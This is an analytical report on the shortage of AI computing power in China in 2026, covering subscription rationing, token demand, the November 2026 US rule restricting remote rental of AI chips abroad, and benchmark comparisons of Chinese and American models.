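ByteDance's assistant Doubao had 345 million monthly users in March, more than any other Chinese AI app. On June 24 ByteDance began charging 68 to 500 yuan a month for larger quotas, mainly for agent tasks, and kept the basic service free. Customers who tested the paid version had waited more than two minutes for agent tasks at busy times, according to 闫俊文 (2026), in *豆包收费，哪来的底气？* ("What Gives Doubao the Confidence to Charge?").

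Doubao's fees are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than Moonshot's pause is. *字节开始跟你算账了* ("ByteDance Starts Counting the Cost") (黄青春, 2026) puts the service's computing costs at 130 million to 240 million yuan a day. A company with costs that high would want paying customers even if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

### Demand and better agents

In June 2026, people and companies in China used about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. The figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, as cited by 01Founder. ByteDance's models accounted for 180 trillion tokens a day, more than a third of the total if tokens were counted the same way in both figures.

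The 42-call coding session described earlier processes about 1.7 million tokens, so 500 trillion tokens a day equals almost 300 million such sessions. Reading all these tokens at the speed the SGLang Team measured for DeepSeek's model would take the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H100s running around the clock. That is about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the computing power available to Chinese companies. This estimate is rough, because cached tokens need far less work and written tokens need more. Services also need spare chips for busy hours, and developers need chips for research.

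A better agent model can worsen the shortage because it attracts more users and each of them gives it longer tasks. According to 创业邦, Z.ai's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that it cut the cost of processing a token by 80 percent from the start of the year, while token use grew more than fortyfold. That would mean the total cost of running its models rose about eightfold. Z.ai also doubled its average API price, so lower prices cannot explain the growth in use.

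Better models have also tended to be larger. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s, compared with nine for DeepSeek-V3.

### Research and customers use the same chips

When a model succeeds, its developer needs chips to serve customers but also has a reason to train the next model. In the earlier example, using all 750 H100s for two weeks of reinforcement learning would leave 30,000 programmers without agents. A company can divide its chips between serving customers and training, but then customers get less capacity and training takes longer.

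Moonshot faced this choice long before K3. The 01Founder essay recalls a 2024 dinner at which a Moonshot founder turned down a deal to serve business customers because the company did not have enough computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in July 2026 that his team knew how to train its models but that a shortage of computing power held it back. According to 第一财经, he has treated short-term revenue as a distraction from building artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek could probably have given its free users more capacity in November if it had done less research.

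Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for data centers with money from shopping, advertising and cloud services. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no comparable business, so they are less able to serve everyone while keeping up their research.

### Rationing in the United States

American developers have also rationed their services, although no export control limits the chips they can buy at home. OpenAI stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for about a month in late 2023. In March 2025, it limited image generation because demand was overloading its chips. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025.

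In 2026 Google's customers complained of similar limits. One subscriber wrote in *I’ve had an AI PRO subscription for almost a year now* that an allowance that refilled after five hours in February now took seven days. Some of these complaints may concern a fault. When users reported the same problem in *[BUG] Pro user, the reset time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude*, a Google employee apologized and said the company would investigate. In *Usage credits are almost zeroed*, another customer who had switched to Alibaba's coding plan called its limits "really generous".

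Some of the Chinese limits were more severe than the American ones, though they do not seem to have lasted longer. In 2025 and 2026 the American companies mostly gave their subscribers less, while Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba turned away people willing to pay. OpenAI's pause in 2023 shows that a company can run out of capacity after a popular release even without export controls.

The price of a service also affects how many people it has to turn away. In May 2026 the long-context version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost more than 40 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to 江宇's (2026) *集体涨价，大模型开始找你“要钱”* ("Prices Rise Across the Board as AI Models Start Asking for Money"). Subscription prices differed less. The table's prices come from 龙's *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？* ("Is the Paid Version of Doubao Expensive?"), except Z.ai's, which come from 创业邦.

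| Service | Cheapest paid plan (yuan per month) | Most expensive plan (yuan per month) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 49 | 699 |
| Doubao | 68 | 500 |
| GLM Coding Plan | 118 | 1,078 |
| ChatGPT | 54 | 1,355 |
| Claude | 135 | 1,355 |

Some of the Chinese shortage comes from low prices, which companies keep down to win users from one another. If DeepSeek charged as much as OpenAI, it would have fewer users and less need for quotas. Low prices also attracted foreign customers. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese companies trying to win over users who were leaving American models because of rising prices.

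The American companies also have far more revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annual revenue of more than $100 billion in mid-2026, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot together had a little over $2 billion, according to an estimate in 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) ("DeepSeek, Zhipu and Kimi Compete for Room at the Frontier"). Even without export controls, the three Chinese companies would have had much less to spend on chips than the two American ones.

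### How much the export controls explain

Lack of money does not fully explain DeepSeek's limits. In October the company reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion), nearly a year of Anthropic's spending on computing power at its rate in the first half of 2026. At that month's mainland price for H200 servers, the full amount would have bought about 140,000 chips. A year earlier, when the servers cost a third as much, it would have bought more than 400,000. American controls helped raise the price by making the chips scarce. But DeepSeek announced its limits only about a month after the reported funding, too soon to have built large new data centers with the money.

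Beijing also caused part of the shortage. Nine days before DeepSeek's limits began, it was still holding up the roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong.

Chinese chipmakers also had supply problems. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that Huawei, ByteDance and others were competing for substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server. This competition is partly an indirect effect of the controls, since Chinese companies would need fewer domestic chips if they could freely buy Nvidia's.

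Z.ai's case is a limited test of whether chips were the bottleneck. The company reopened its plan after expanding its data centers, and in August TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that the company had added more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. But it raised prices at the same time, which may have reduced demand enough to make room for new subscribers.

The comparison with American companies shows that rationing alone does not prove that export controls work. The comparison cannot show how much capacity Chinese companies would have had without the controls, because they also differ from American ones in revenue, prices and government policy. The high price of H200s in China is stronger evidence, since it shows that buyers with money could not get enough chips at the normal price.

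### Prices, smaller models and more software

Chinese developers responded first by charging for the computing power that each task uses. Moonshot used to give subscribers a fixed number of tasks, such as 20 uses of its agent, and counted a simple task the same as a complex one. It now deducts credits based on the resources a task uses, according to its Kimi membership page. Z.ai does the same under its new plan, with published rates for input, output and cached tokens. It charges fewer credits at quiet times and all weekend, according to 凤凰网's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026) ("Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan Returns").

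Alibaba also tries to attract more use when demand is low. In June it began charging less for its Qwen models on its coding platform during US working hours (Shen 2026, *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*). The working day on the US East Coast runs from about 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. in Beijing, so Alibaba seems to have had spare chips at night, even though it had closed its cheapest coding plan a few months earlier.

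API prices moved in both directions. The average price of tokens in China rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 in 2026, according to the institute cited by 01Founder. The average covers different models and billing methods, so it may have risen partly because customers moved to more expensive models. In May DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on V4 Pro permanent, but in August it warned customers to expect a substantial increase in its API prices, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026). In November Alibaba introduced lower API prices with its new flagship model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). A large cloud company with spare capacity can afford to lower prices more easily than DeepSeek can.

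Developers also tried to get more out of each chip. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3, so it needs much less memory. 江宇 reports that DeepSeek cut the cost of running a million tokens by 73 percent by improving its methods and adapting its models to Chinese chips.

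Moonshot chose to make its next model, K3, larger. According to 未尽研究, its engineers concluded that earlier models had too little pretraining, and that the short-term gains from letting them reason for longer had hidden this. K3 came close to the best American models on several important tests, and Moonshot then could not serve everyone who wanted to use it.

财新网 reports that as releases of new models slowed, several Chinese developers put more work into application suites and harnesses, the programs that give an agent its tools and instructions. Observers expected delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4. Better software can make an agent more useful without another large training run, but it saves computing power for customers only if the agent then finishes its tasks in fewer steps.

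In the longer run, these companies are counting on more Chinese chips. 01Founder cites reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950-series chips. If all of them are the 950DT version, they will match about 80,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 190,000 in memory bandwidth. They would therefore ease the shortage for running agents more than the shortage for pretraining.

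### Open weights and who pays for inference

A developer that cannot serve everyone can publish its model's parameters and let other companies run the model. Moonshot planned to do this with K3 by July 27, eight days after it stopped selling subscriptions. Nobody else could run K3 yet when sales stopped, but The Decoder took the pause as a sign that open models do not reduce a developer's need for computing power.

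American companies are well placed to use such models because they can buy Nvidia's best chips. 未尽研究 reports that CoreWeave and similar cloud companies compete to offer open models as soon as they are released. The code editor company Cursor adapted an earlier Kimi model, and the legal AI company Harvey has begun to build on K3. American lawyers can therefore use an agent based on K3 even when Moonshot lacks the capacity to accept new subscribers in China.

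The company that hosts the model pays for the chips, electricity and engineers, and recovers the cost from its customers. Moonshot pays nothing for this use, but it paid to train the model and may earn nothing from this use. It also does not get the records of how people use the agent, which could help it improve the next version.

Small companies and universities can download K3 but would struggle to run it. At one byte per parameter, K3 needs at least five servers with eight H100s each. At $2 per chip-hour, those servers cost $1,920 a day, compared with $768 for DeepSeek-V3. Most would have to pay a cloud company to run K3 for them. Open weights let them choose among providers, but companies and countries that already have many chips gain the most.

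People in China benefit if Chinese cloud companies have spare chips to run the model, or if foreign users switch from Moonshot's own service to a host abroad, freeing some of Moonshot's capacity. Neither helps Moonshot train its next model, because it still has to do that on chips it owns or rents.

Chinese developers now want a share of the money others earn from their open models. Moonshot released K3 under its own license, which 未尽研究 describes as an attempt to capture some of the model's value. Alibaba reportedly plans to take a share of large commercial users' revenue from its next open-weight Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). If such terms hold up, American cloud companies would help pay to train Chinese models but might also host fewer of them.

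## November 2026: licenses for renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could legally rent AI chips over a network because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had decided, years before the chip controls, that renting out computing power is not an export. In reply to a letter about cloud computing, the agency reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer sends data and gets results back, but the computer stays where it is. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

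BIS kept a few limits. The export regulations still applied to any software or manuals the provider sent the customer that were not publicly available. An American provider also needed a license if it knew its service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it. Both opinions answered narrow questions, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). But cloud companies relied on the opinions, which still applied when BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022. A company in Shenzhen needed a license to receive an H100, but it could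 remotely use one in Malaysia or Texas without a license.

### Arguments for and against controlling rentals

Six months before BIS changed its position, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, set out the arguments. Supporters of controls thought it made little sense to deny a company a chip and then let it use the same chip over the internet. Owning the hardware matters for an autonomous weapon, which cannot depend on a distant data center, but not for training a large model. At least eleven Chinese organizations with links to the state had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

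Supporters also expected rental controls to give Washington more bargaining power, because Beijing would care more about chip licenses if its companies had no other source of advanced chips. Events in 2026 partly support this. Beijing rejected most of the H200s that Washington had licensed while Chinese companies were renting newer chips in Southeast Asia. But Beijing was also protecting its own chipmakers, and it might have rejected the H200s even if Chinese companies couldn't rent chips abroad.

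Opponents wanted to keep rental controls in reserve because, as Tan explains, the United States can cut off rented chips only once and might gain more by doing so in a crisis. The Institute for Progress expected rented computing power to nearly triple during 2027, so a later cutoff would have hurt Chinese developers more but given them time to train more models first. Whether to wait therefore depended on how dangerous officials thought the next few models would be.

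Another argument was that rentals let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, since US law allows the agencies to collect information on foreigners from American cloud companies. This argument is less convincing for the rentals that worried officials most. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, and some of the providers were not American. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Osaka, for example, was with a Japanese company.

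Some opponents doubted that individual rentals were large enough to matter. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That understates what the chips can do. If they were B200s running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in 18 days, though training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take a year and a half. Tencent and ByteDance also rented far more chips than INF Tech.

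Opponents also warned that data centers might switch to Chinese chips if checking customers became too expensive. This was unlikely to happen soon because Chinese chipmakers could not yet meet demand in China.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress considered changing the law to treat remote access like an export. The House of Representatives first passed a bill to do this in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler introduced a new version, the Remote Access Security Act, in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. In March it was still before the Senate Banking Committee.

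The bill would let BIS require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers access that is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", so a cloud company that carelessly failed to check a customer could be liable. The bill would not require any licenses until BIS decided which chips, customers and uses needed them.

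The House version applies to any use. According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate version specifically mentions training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that violates human rights. Running a finished agent fits that description less clearly, even if the agent does the same harmful work.

In November 2026, BIS attached conditions to shipments of American chips to data centers abroad. It did not need the bill to restrict these data centers, because their operators have to import the chips.

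### How the rule came about

BIS released the rule on November 16, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that affair. But the Commerce Department was already finalizing a long-expected rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, so the affair probably influenced the release date more than the content.

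The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS now has to interpret and enforce definitions that other agencies drafted.

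It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments and considers changes. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

### Which rentals need a license

A seller now needs a license to ship AI chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide Chinese companies with computing power of more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). The rule also applies if the computing power is for companies from Macau or from D:5 countries other than China, or for foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies, including the Chinese ones.

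The data center can be in any foreign country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as applying to data centers in embargoed countries, but it is the customer or its parent company that must be based in one. A data center in Japan or Norway needs a license if it rents enough chips to Tencent.

The license covers the shipment of the chips, and BIS does not treat the rental itself as an export, so it can keep most of its 2009 position. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services.

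If a data center starts serving Chinese companies after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. This applies even to someone who bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. A license is still required if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use the exception that American rules often make for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

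"Knowledge" in the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot safely ignore obvious signs. BIS also expects sellers and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A Singapore start-up with Chinese founders but no Chinese parent company would not automatically count as Chinese, but a data center would have to find out who controls it.

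BIS reviews these applications case by case, so it is more lenient toward Chinese renters than toward Chinese owners. It would apply a presumption of denial if ByteDance wanted B200s for its own data center in Singapore, but it would consider the application on its merits if a Singaporean company wanted the same chips to rent to ByteDance.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold equals about 757 H100s, almost exactly the size of the example cluster used earlier. It takes five 72-chip racks of B200-generation chips to exceed it.

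The table shows how many chips of each type a data center could provide to Chinese customers without a license, and what a developer could do with all of them. It uses the earlier assumptions, including that pretraining runs at 40 percent of peak speed and that the number of sessions rises with memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips below the threshold | Days to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | Coding-agent sessions |
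|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 127 | 3,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 127 | 4,300 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 126 | 3,200 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 190 | 1,900 |

The newest chip does worst because its high TPP comes from very fast arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which does not speed up ordinary training. The H200 is best for running agents because its extra memory bandwidth does not raise its TPP. A Chinese developer that wants to stay below the threshold should therefore rent H200s.

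As in the earlier example, a small company could use this much computing power to improve an open-weight model with reinforcement learning and then run coding agents for about 30,000 programmers. But it could not train a frontier model from scratch, because the 10²⁶ operations required would take more than ten years.

The large Chinese developers rented far more than this. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia were about 7 times the threshold, Tencent's 15,000 in Osaka 45 times, and ByteDance's 36,000 in Malaysia 108 times. Even DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been almost three times the threshold.

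It is less clear how BIS will count several small customers. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as the total computing power a data center provides to such companies. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 400 H100s each would put the data center over the limit. But BIS refers in its introduction to computing power for "an entity", which could mean it counts each customer separately.

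### Linked data centers

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several of its own buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

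A Chinese developer could still try to rent 757 H200s from each of ten unrelated companies. Those 7,570 chips could run about 43,000 coding-agent sessions, enough for 430,000 programmers. The developer would need software to send each user to a data center with spare capacity, and BIS might consider that software a link between the data centers. If it did not, the threshold would do little to limit agent services, though it would still seriously hinder pretraining.

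Foreign cloud companies can also serve Chinese open-weight models to users abroad. If Moonshot rents chips in Singapore to run Kimi K3, the data center is providing computing power to a Chinese company. But a Singaporean cloud company that downloads K3 and sells access to Indonesian customers is using the chips for its own business, so it appears to need no license under BIS's new end-use control. That might change if the company paid Moonshot a share of its revenue, because the control also covers computing power provided "for" a Chinese company.

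### The exemption for recommendation systems

Chinese companies can still rent any number of chips for commercial recommendation systems. This matters most to ByteDance and to shopping companies such as Alibaba, which run large ones.

The exemption will be hard to enforce because the same chips can often do work it doesn't cover. A company could rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos during the day and use them at night to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. That change of use would need a license, but the data center's operator might not notice it. The operator could look for differences in network traffic or inspect the software, but customers usually expect their cloud provider not to do this.

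### Existing contracts

Data centers that already provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Without one, they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on the way have a 30-day grace period.

The threat concerns future exports because BIS has less power over chips that have already arrived. If a data center bought its chips legally and keeps serving the same customer, nobody is shipping them or changing how they are used. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". A data center might win that argument in court and still lose its supply of new chips, which few operators could do without.

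Many Chinese customers have reserved computing power for five to seven years, according to Tan. An operator that had used such a contract to borrow money had 90 days to get a license or find another customer, or it risked losing its supplier. Finding another customer may be fairly easy while chips are scarce worldwide, but the new one may want different hardware or a lower price.

### Five more countries

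The rule also requires a license for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The requirement does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier files reports.

This part targets smuggling more than renting. Japan is not on the list, although Tencent rented thousands of chips there. The examples show how the two requirements work together for new B200 shipments.

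| Buyer and use | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian university, for its own research | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysian cloud company, to rent to local start-ups | Yes, because of the destination |
| American cloud company in Malaysia, to rent to local start-ups | No, if the supplier files reports |
| American cloud company in Malaysia, to rent 1,000 chips to ByteDance | Yes, because of the end use |
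| Japanese cloud company, to rent to local start-ups | No |
| Japanese cloud company, to rent 1,000 chips to Tencent | Yes, because of the end use |

Local cloud companies in the five countries are now at a disadvantage to American ones. Both need BIS's permission to rent large clusters to Chinese developers, but only the local companies need it to serve their neighbors. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Brazilian company needs a license to sell its used servers to a local university.

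Developers in these countries can still build agents on rented chips or through an API. The 12 million TPP threshold does not apply to them, so a Brazilian start-up could rent 5,000 H100s from an American cloud company in São Paulo. Owning the same chips is harder. If BIS approves most applications, as it promised to do for similar countries in 2023, the main obstacle will be delay. A small company may also struggle to prepare an application that satisfies BIS, and suppliers may prefer customers who need no license.

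The Diffusion Rule would have been easier on small buyers in one way, because each could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. A Malaysian university might therefore have preferred it. But it would also have capped each country's total, which the new rule does not, so a company planning a cluster of 100,000 chips in Johor might prefer the new rule.

Governments have an incentive to help with enforcement because BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status under the export rules. Singapore's government said it does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent" other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Its ministries were studying how the measure would affect the country (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026).

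### Chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Another part of the rule tightens the January 2025 checks on chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which must presume that an advanced chip needs a license. An April notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) describes three ways to overcome this presumption. They depend on whether BIS has approved the chip's designer or the packaging company, or whether the designer meets the criteria to count as authorized.

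If a chip came from another designer, factories and packaging companies could rely on its features, such as a low transistor count. The November rule removes some of these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This will make it harder for a Chinese designer to have a powerful chip made in Taiwan by keeping it just under 30 billion transistors, a practice the House Select Committee on the CCP had complained about.

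The change may also affect designers outside China. BIS applies the stricter treatment to designers in places where AI chips need a license, which now include Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil. A start-up there developing its own chip for running agents may need BIS's approval before a foreign factory will accept the order.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its national caps and its special export classification for the parameters of closed models. An American developer that wants to install its best closed model in India, for example, no longer has to worry that BIS might revive the license requirement for those parameters.

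### First effects on developers and data centers

Most of the reported effects on Chinese developers are still forecasts. Tencent has said the restrictions could affect its training timelines, and Alibaba has warned about their consequences. Reuters reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed. It also reported that the time between Moonshot's releases could double if the company loses access to chips overseas.

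The 15,000 chips that Tencent rented in Osaka could train a model using 10²⁶ operations in about 86 days at 40 percent of peak speed. The roughly 10,000 H200s it had received by August would need 293 days. Tencent has other chips, so the real delay could be much shorter, but a company that loses its best cluster cannot simply move the work to the chips it has at home.

The forecast for Moonshot is plausible if about half of the computing power it uses for development is abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a little over three months after K3, so doubling that interval would mean about two releases a year. However, releases also depend on data, ideas and staff, and Moonshot could keep to its schedule by training smaller models or by using chips that currently serve its customers.

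The delay to GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence of the rule's effect. Observers already blamed the shortage of computing power in China for slower releases, and a model due around the end of 2026 would have been in development well before November. The rule could lengthen such a delay but is unlikely to have started it.

The effects reached data centers sooner. Some server shipments reportedly stopped and lenders suspended loans, which could happen without BIS refusing a license. A server maker risks heavy penalties if it ships to the wrong customer, so it has reason to hold an order until its lawyers have checked it. A bank that lends against several years of rent from a Chinese tenant needs to know whether the tenant can stay. These interruptions could end within months if BIS grants licenses or the data centers find other customers.

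### How Beijing could respond

China has retaliated against similar measures before. In 2025, the United States extended some export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry then imposed broad restrictions on rare earth exports, partly in response to American tariffs. The two governments suspended these measures for a year. Tan notes that China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, which American weapons makers depend on, so new export restrictions could cause serious harm.

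Beijing could also replace some of the lost chips by relaxing its own import limits. The roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong have more than half as much arithmetic capacity as all the chips that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies were renting abroad in early 2026. Admitting them would weaken Beijing's policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers, and Nvidia would have to agree to sell them. But Beijing was able to refuse the H200s partly because Chinese companies had access to better chips elsewhere, and the new rule threatens that access.

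If Beijing does neither, Chinese developers will depend more on Huawei and other domestic suppliers. That would fit the government's long-term plans, but those suppliers cannot quickly replace a million rented H100-equivalents, especially for training.

### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS already had trouble tracking the chips themselves, as the missing Megaspeed chips suggest. Tracking who uses a chip is harder because the user can change in seconds without the chip moving. The US Government Accountability Office found that BIS was stretched thin just enforcing the hardware rules, according to Tan, so data centers will have to do much of the work of identifying users.

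A Chinese developer could rent chips through a shell company in another country, hide its location with a virtual private network, or split its work among several providers. Data centers earn money from these customers, so they have a reason not to investigate them closely. An honest operator can check a company's registration and owners, but may not be able to tell whether a Singaporean customer is reselling capacity to someone in Beijing.

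Large clusters are much harder to hide. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a site with 15,000 B200s needs about 30 megawatts of power, as well as several hundred million dollars' worth of hardware and a customer who can pay for it. Reporters had found most of the big rentals before the rule existed, often from company announcements or people involved in the deals. BIS could start with those rentals and require the operators to show who is using the chips.

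Enforcement is therefore likely to work better against pretraining, which needs one large cluster, than against running agents, which can use many small ones.

### Data centers inside the United States

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes". But the rule leaves a large loophole open, because a Chinese company can still rent chips in Texas. Selling a chip to an American data center is not an export, and BIS still does not treat renting it to a Chinese company as one. SemiAnalysis has pointed out this gap.

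Most of the world's advanced AI chips are in the United States, so a Chinese developer could rent enough of them there if American companies were willing. It could train a model in Texas, then download the parameters and run it in China. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this.

Little public information exists on how many Chinese companies already rent chips in the United States. They probably prefer other countries because American authorities can more easily collect intelligence or intervene at home. An American cloud company that accepts a large Chinese customer would also risk angering Congress. Both sides therefore have reasons for caution even without a license requirement, which the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS impose.

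## How much of the gap in agent ability the chip limits explain

In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about three to eight months, depending on the measure. The gap was wider on long agent tasks that developers could not see in advance. The chip limits probably account for part of this lag, but the lag began before the limits did. Chinese developers have also made up for some of the chip shortage by training on the outputs of American models.

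### The lag in months

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch AI calculates how long ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

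The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the same US department as BIS, runs its own tests. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which uses the scores that best fit the test results. That gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about six times in ten.

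Two months later the lag looked slightly shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released in June, as similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills.

Other measures give shorter lags. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an earlier American model within 93 days on another composite, the Progress Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

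The measure designed for agents, the "time horizon", is the least up to date on China. It is estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were at the level of the best models from late 2024. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it has limited capacity and skips some releases. In about April 2026, METR's newer dataset contained no Chinese models, according to a forum post by louismegatron.

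### Results on agent tasks

CAISI's tests include two kinds of software work. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of real bugs to fix. In PortBench, a private test, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and pass hidden tests. The third test in the table, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult hacking puzzles. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | CTF-Archive |
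|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 90 | 80 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 81 | 78 | 71 |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 79 | 60 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 75 | 42 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 73 | 41 | 32 |

On the public test, GLM-5.2 was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5. On the private one, it was 36 points behind.

The gap was similar on long hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), published by the British and American government institutes, included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two most reliable American models.

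*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports results from a second test, which asks models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 percent, and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. The institutes had switched off some safeguards on the American models, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference.

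Moonshot reported that its next model, K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and agent tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 67.2 percent, which is close enough to suggest that Moonshot reported its result honestly. On Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models.

### Why the measures disagree

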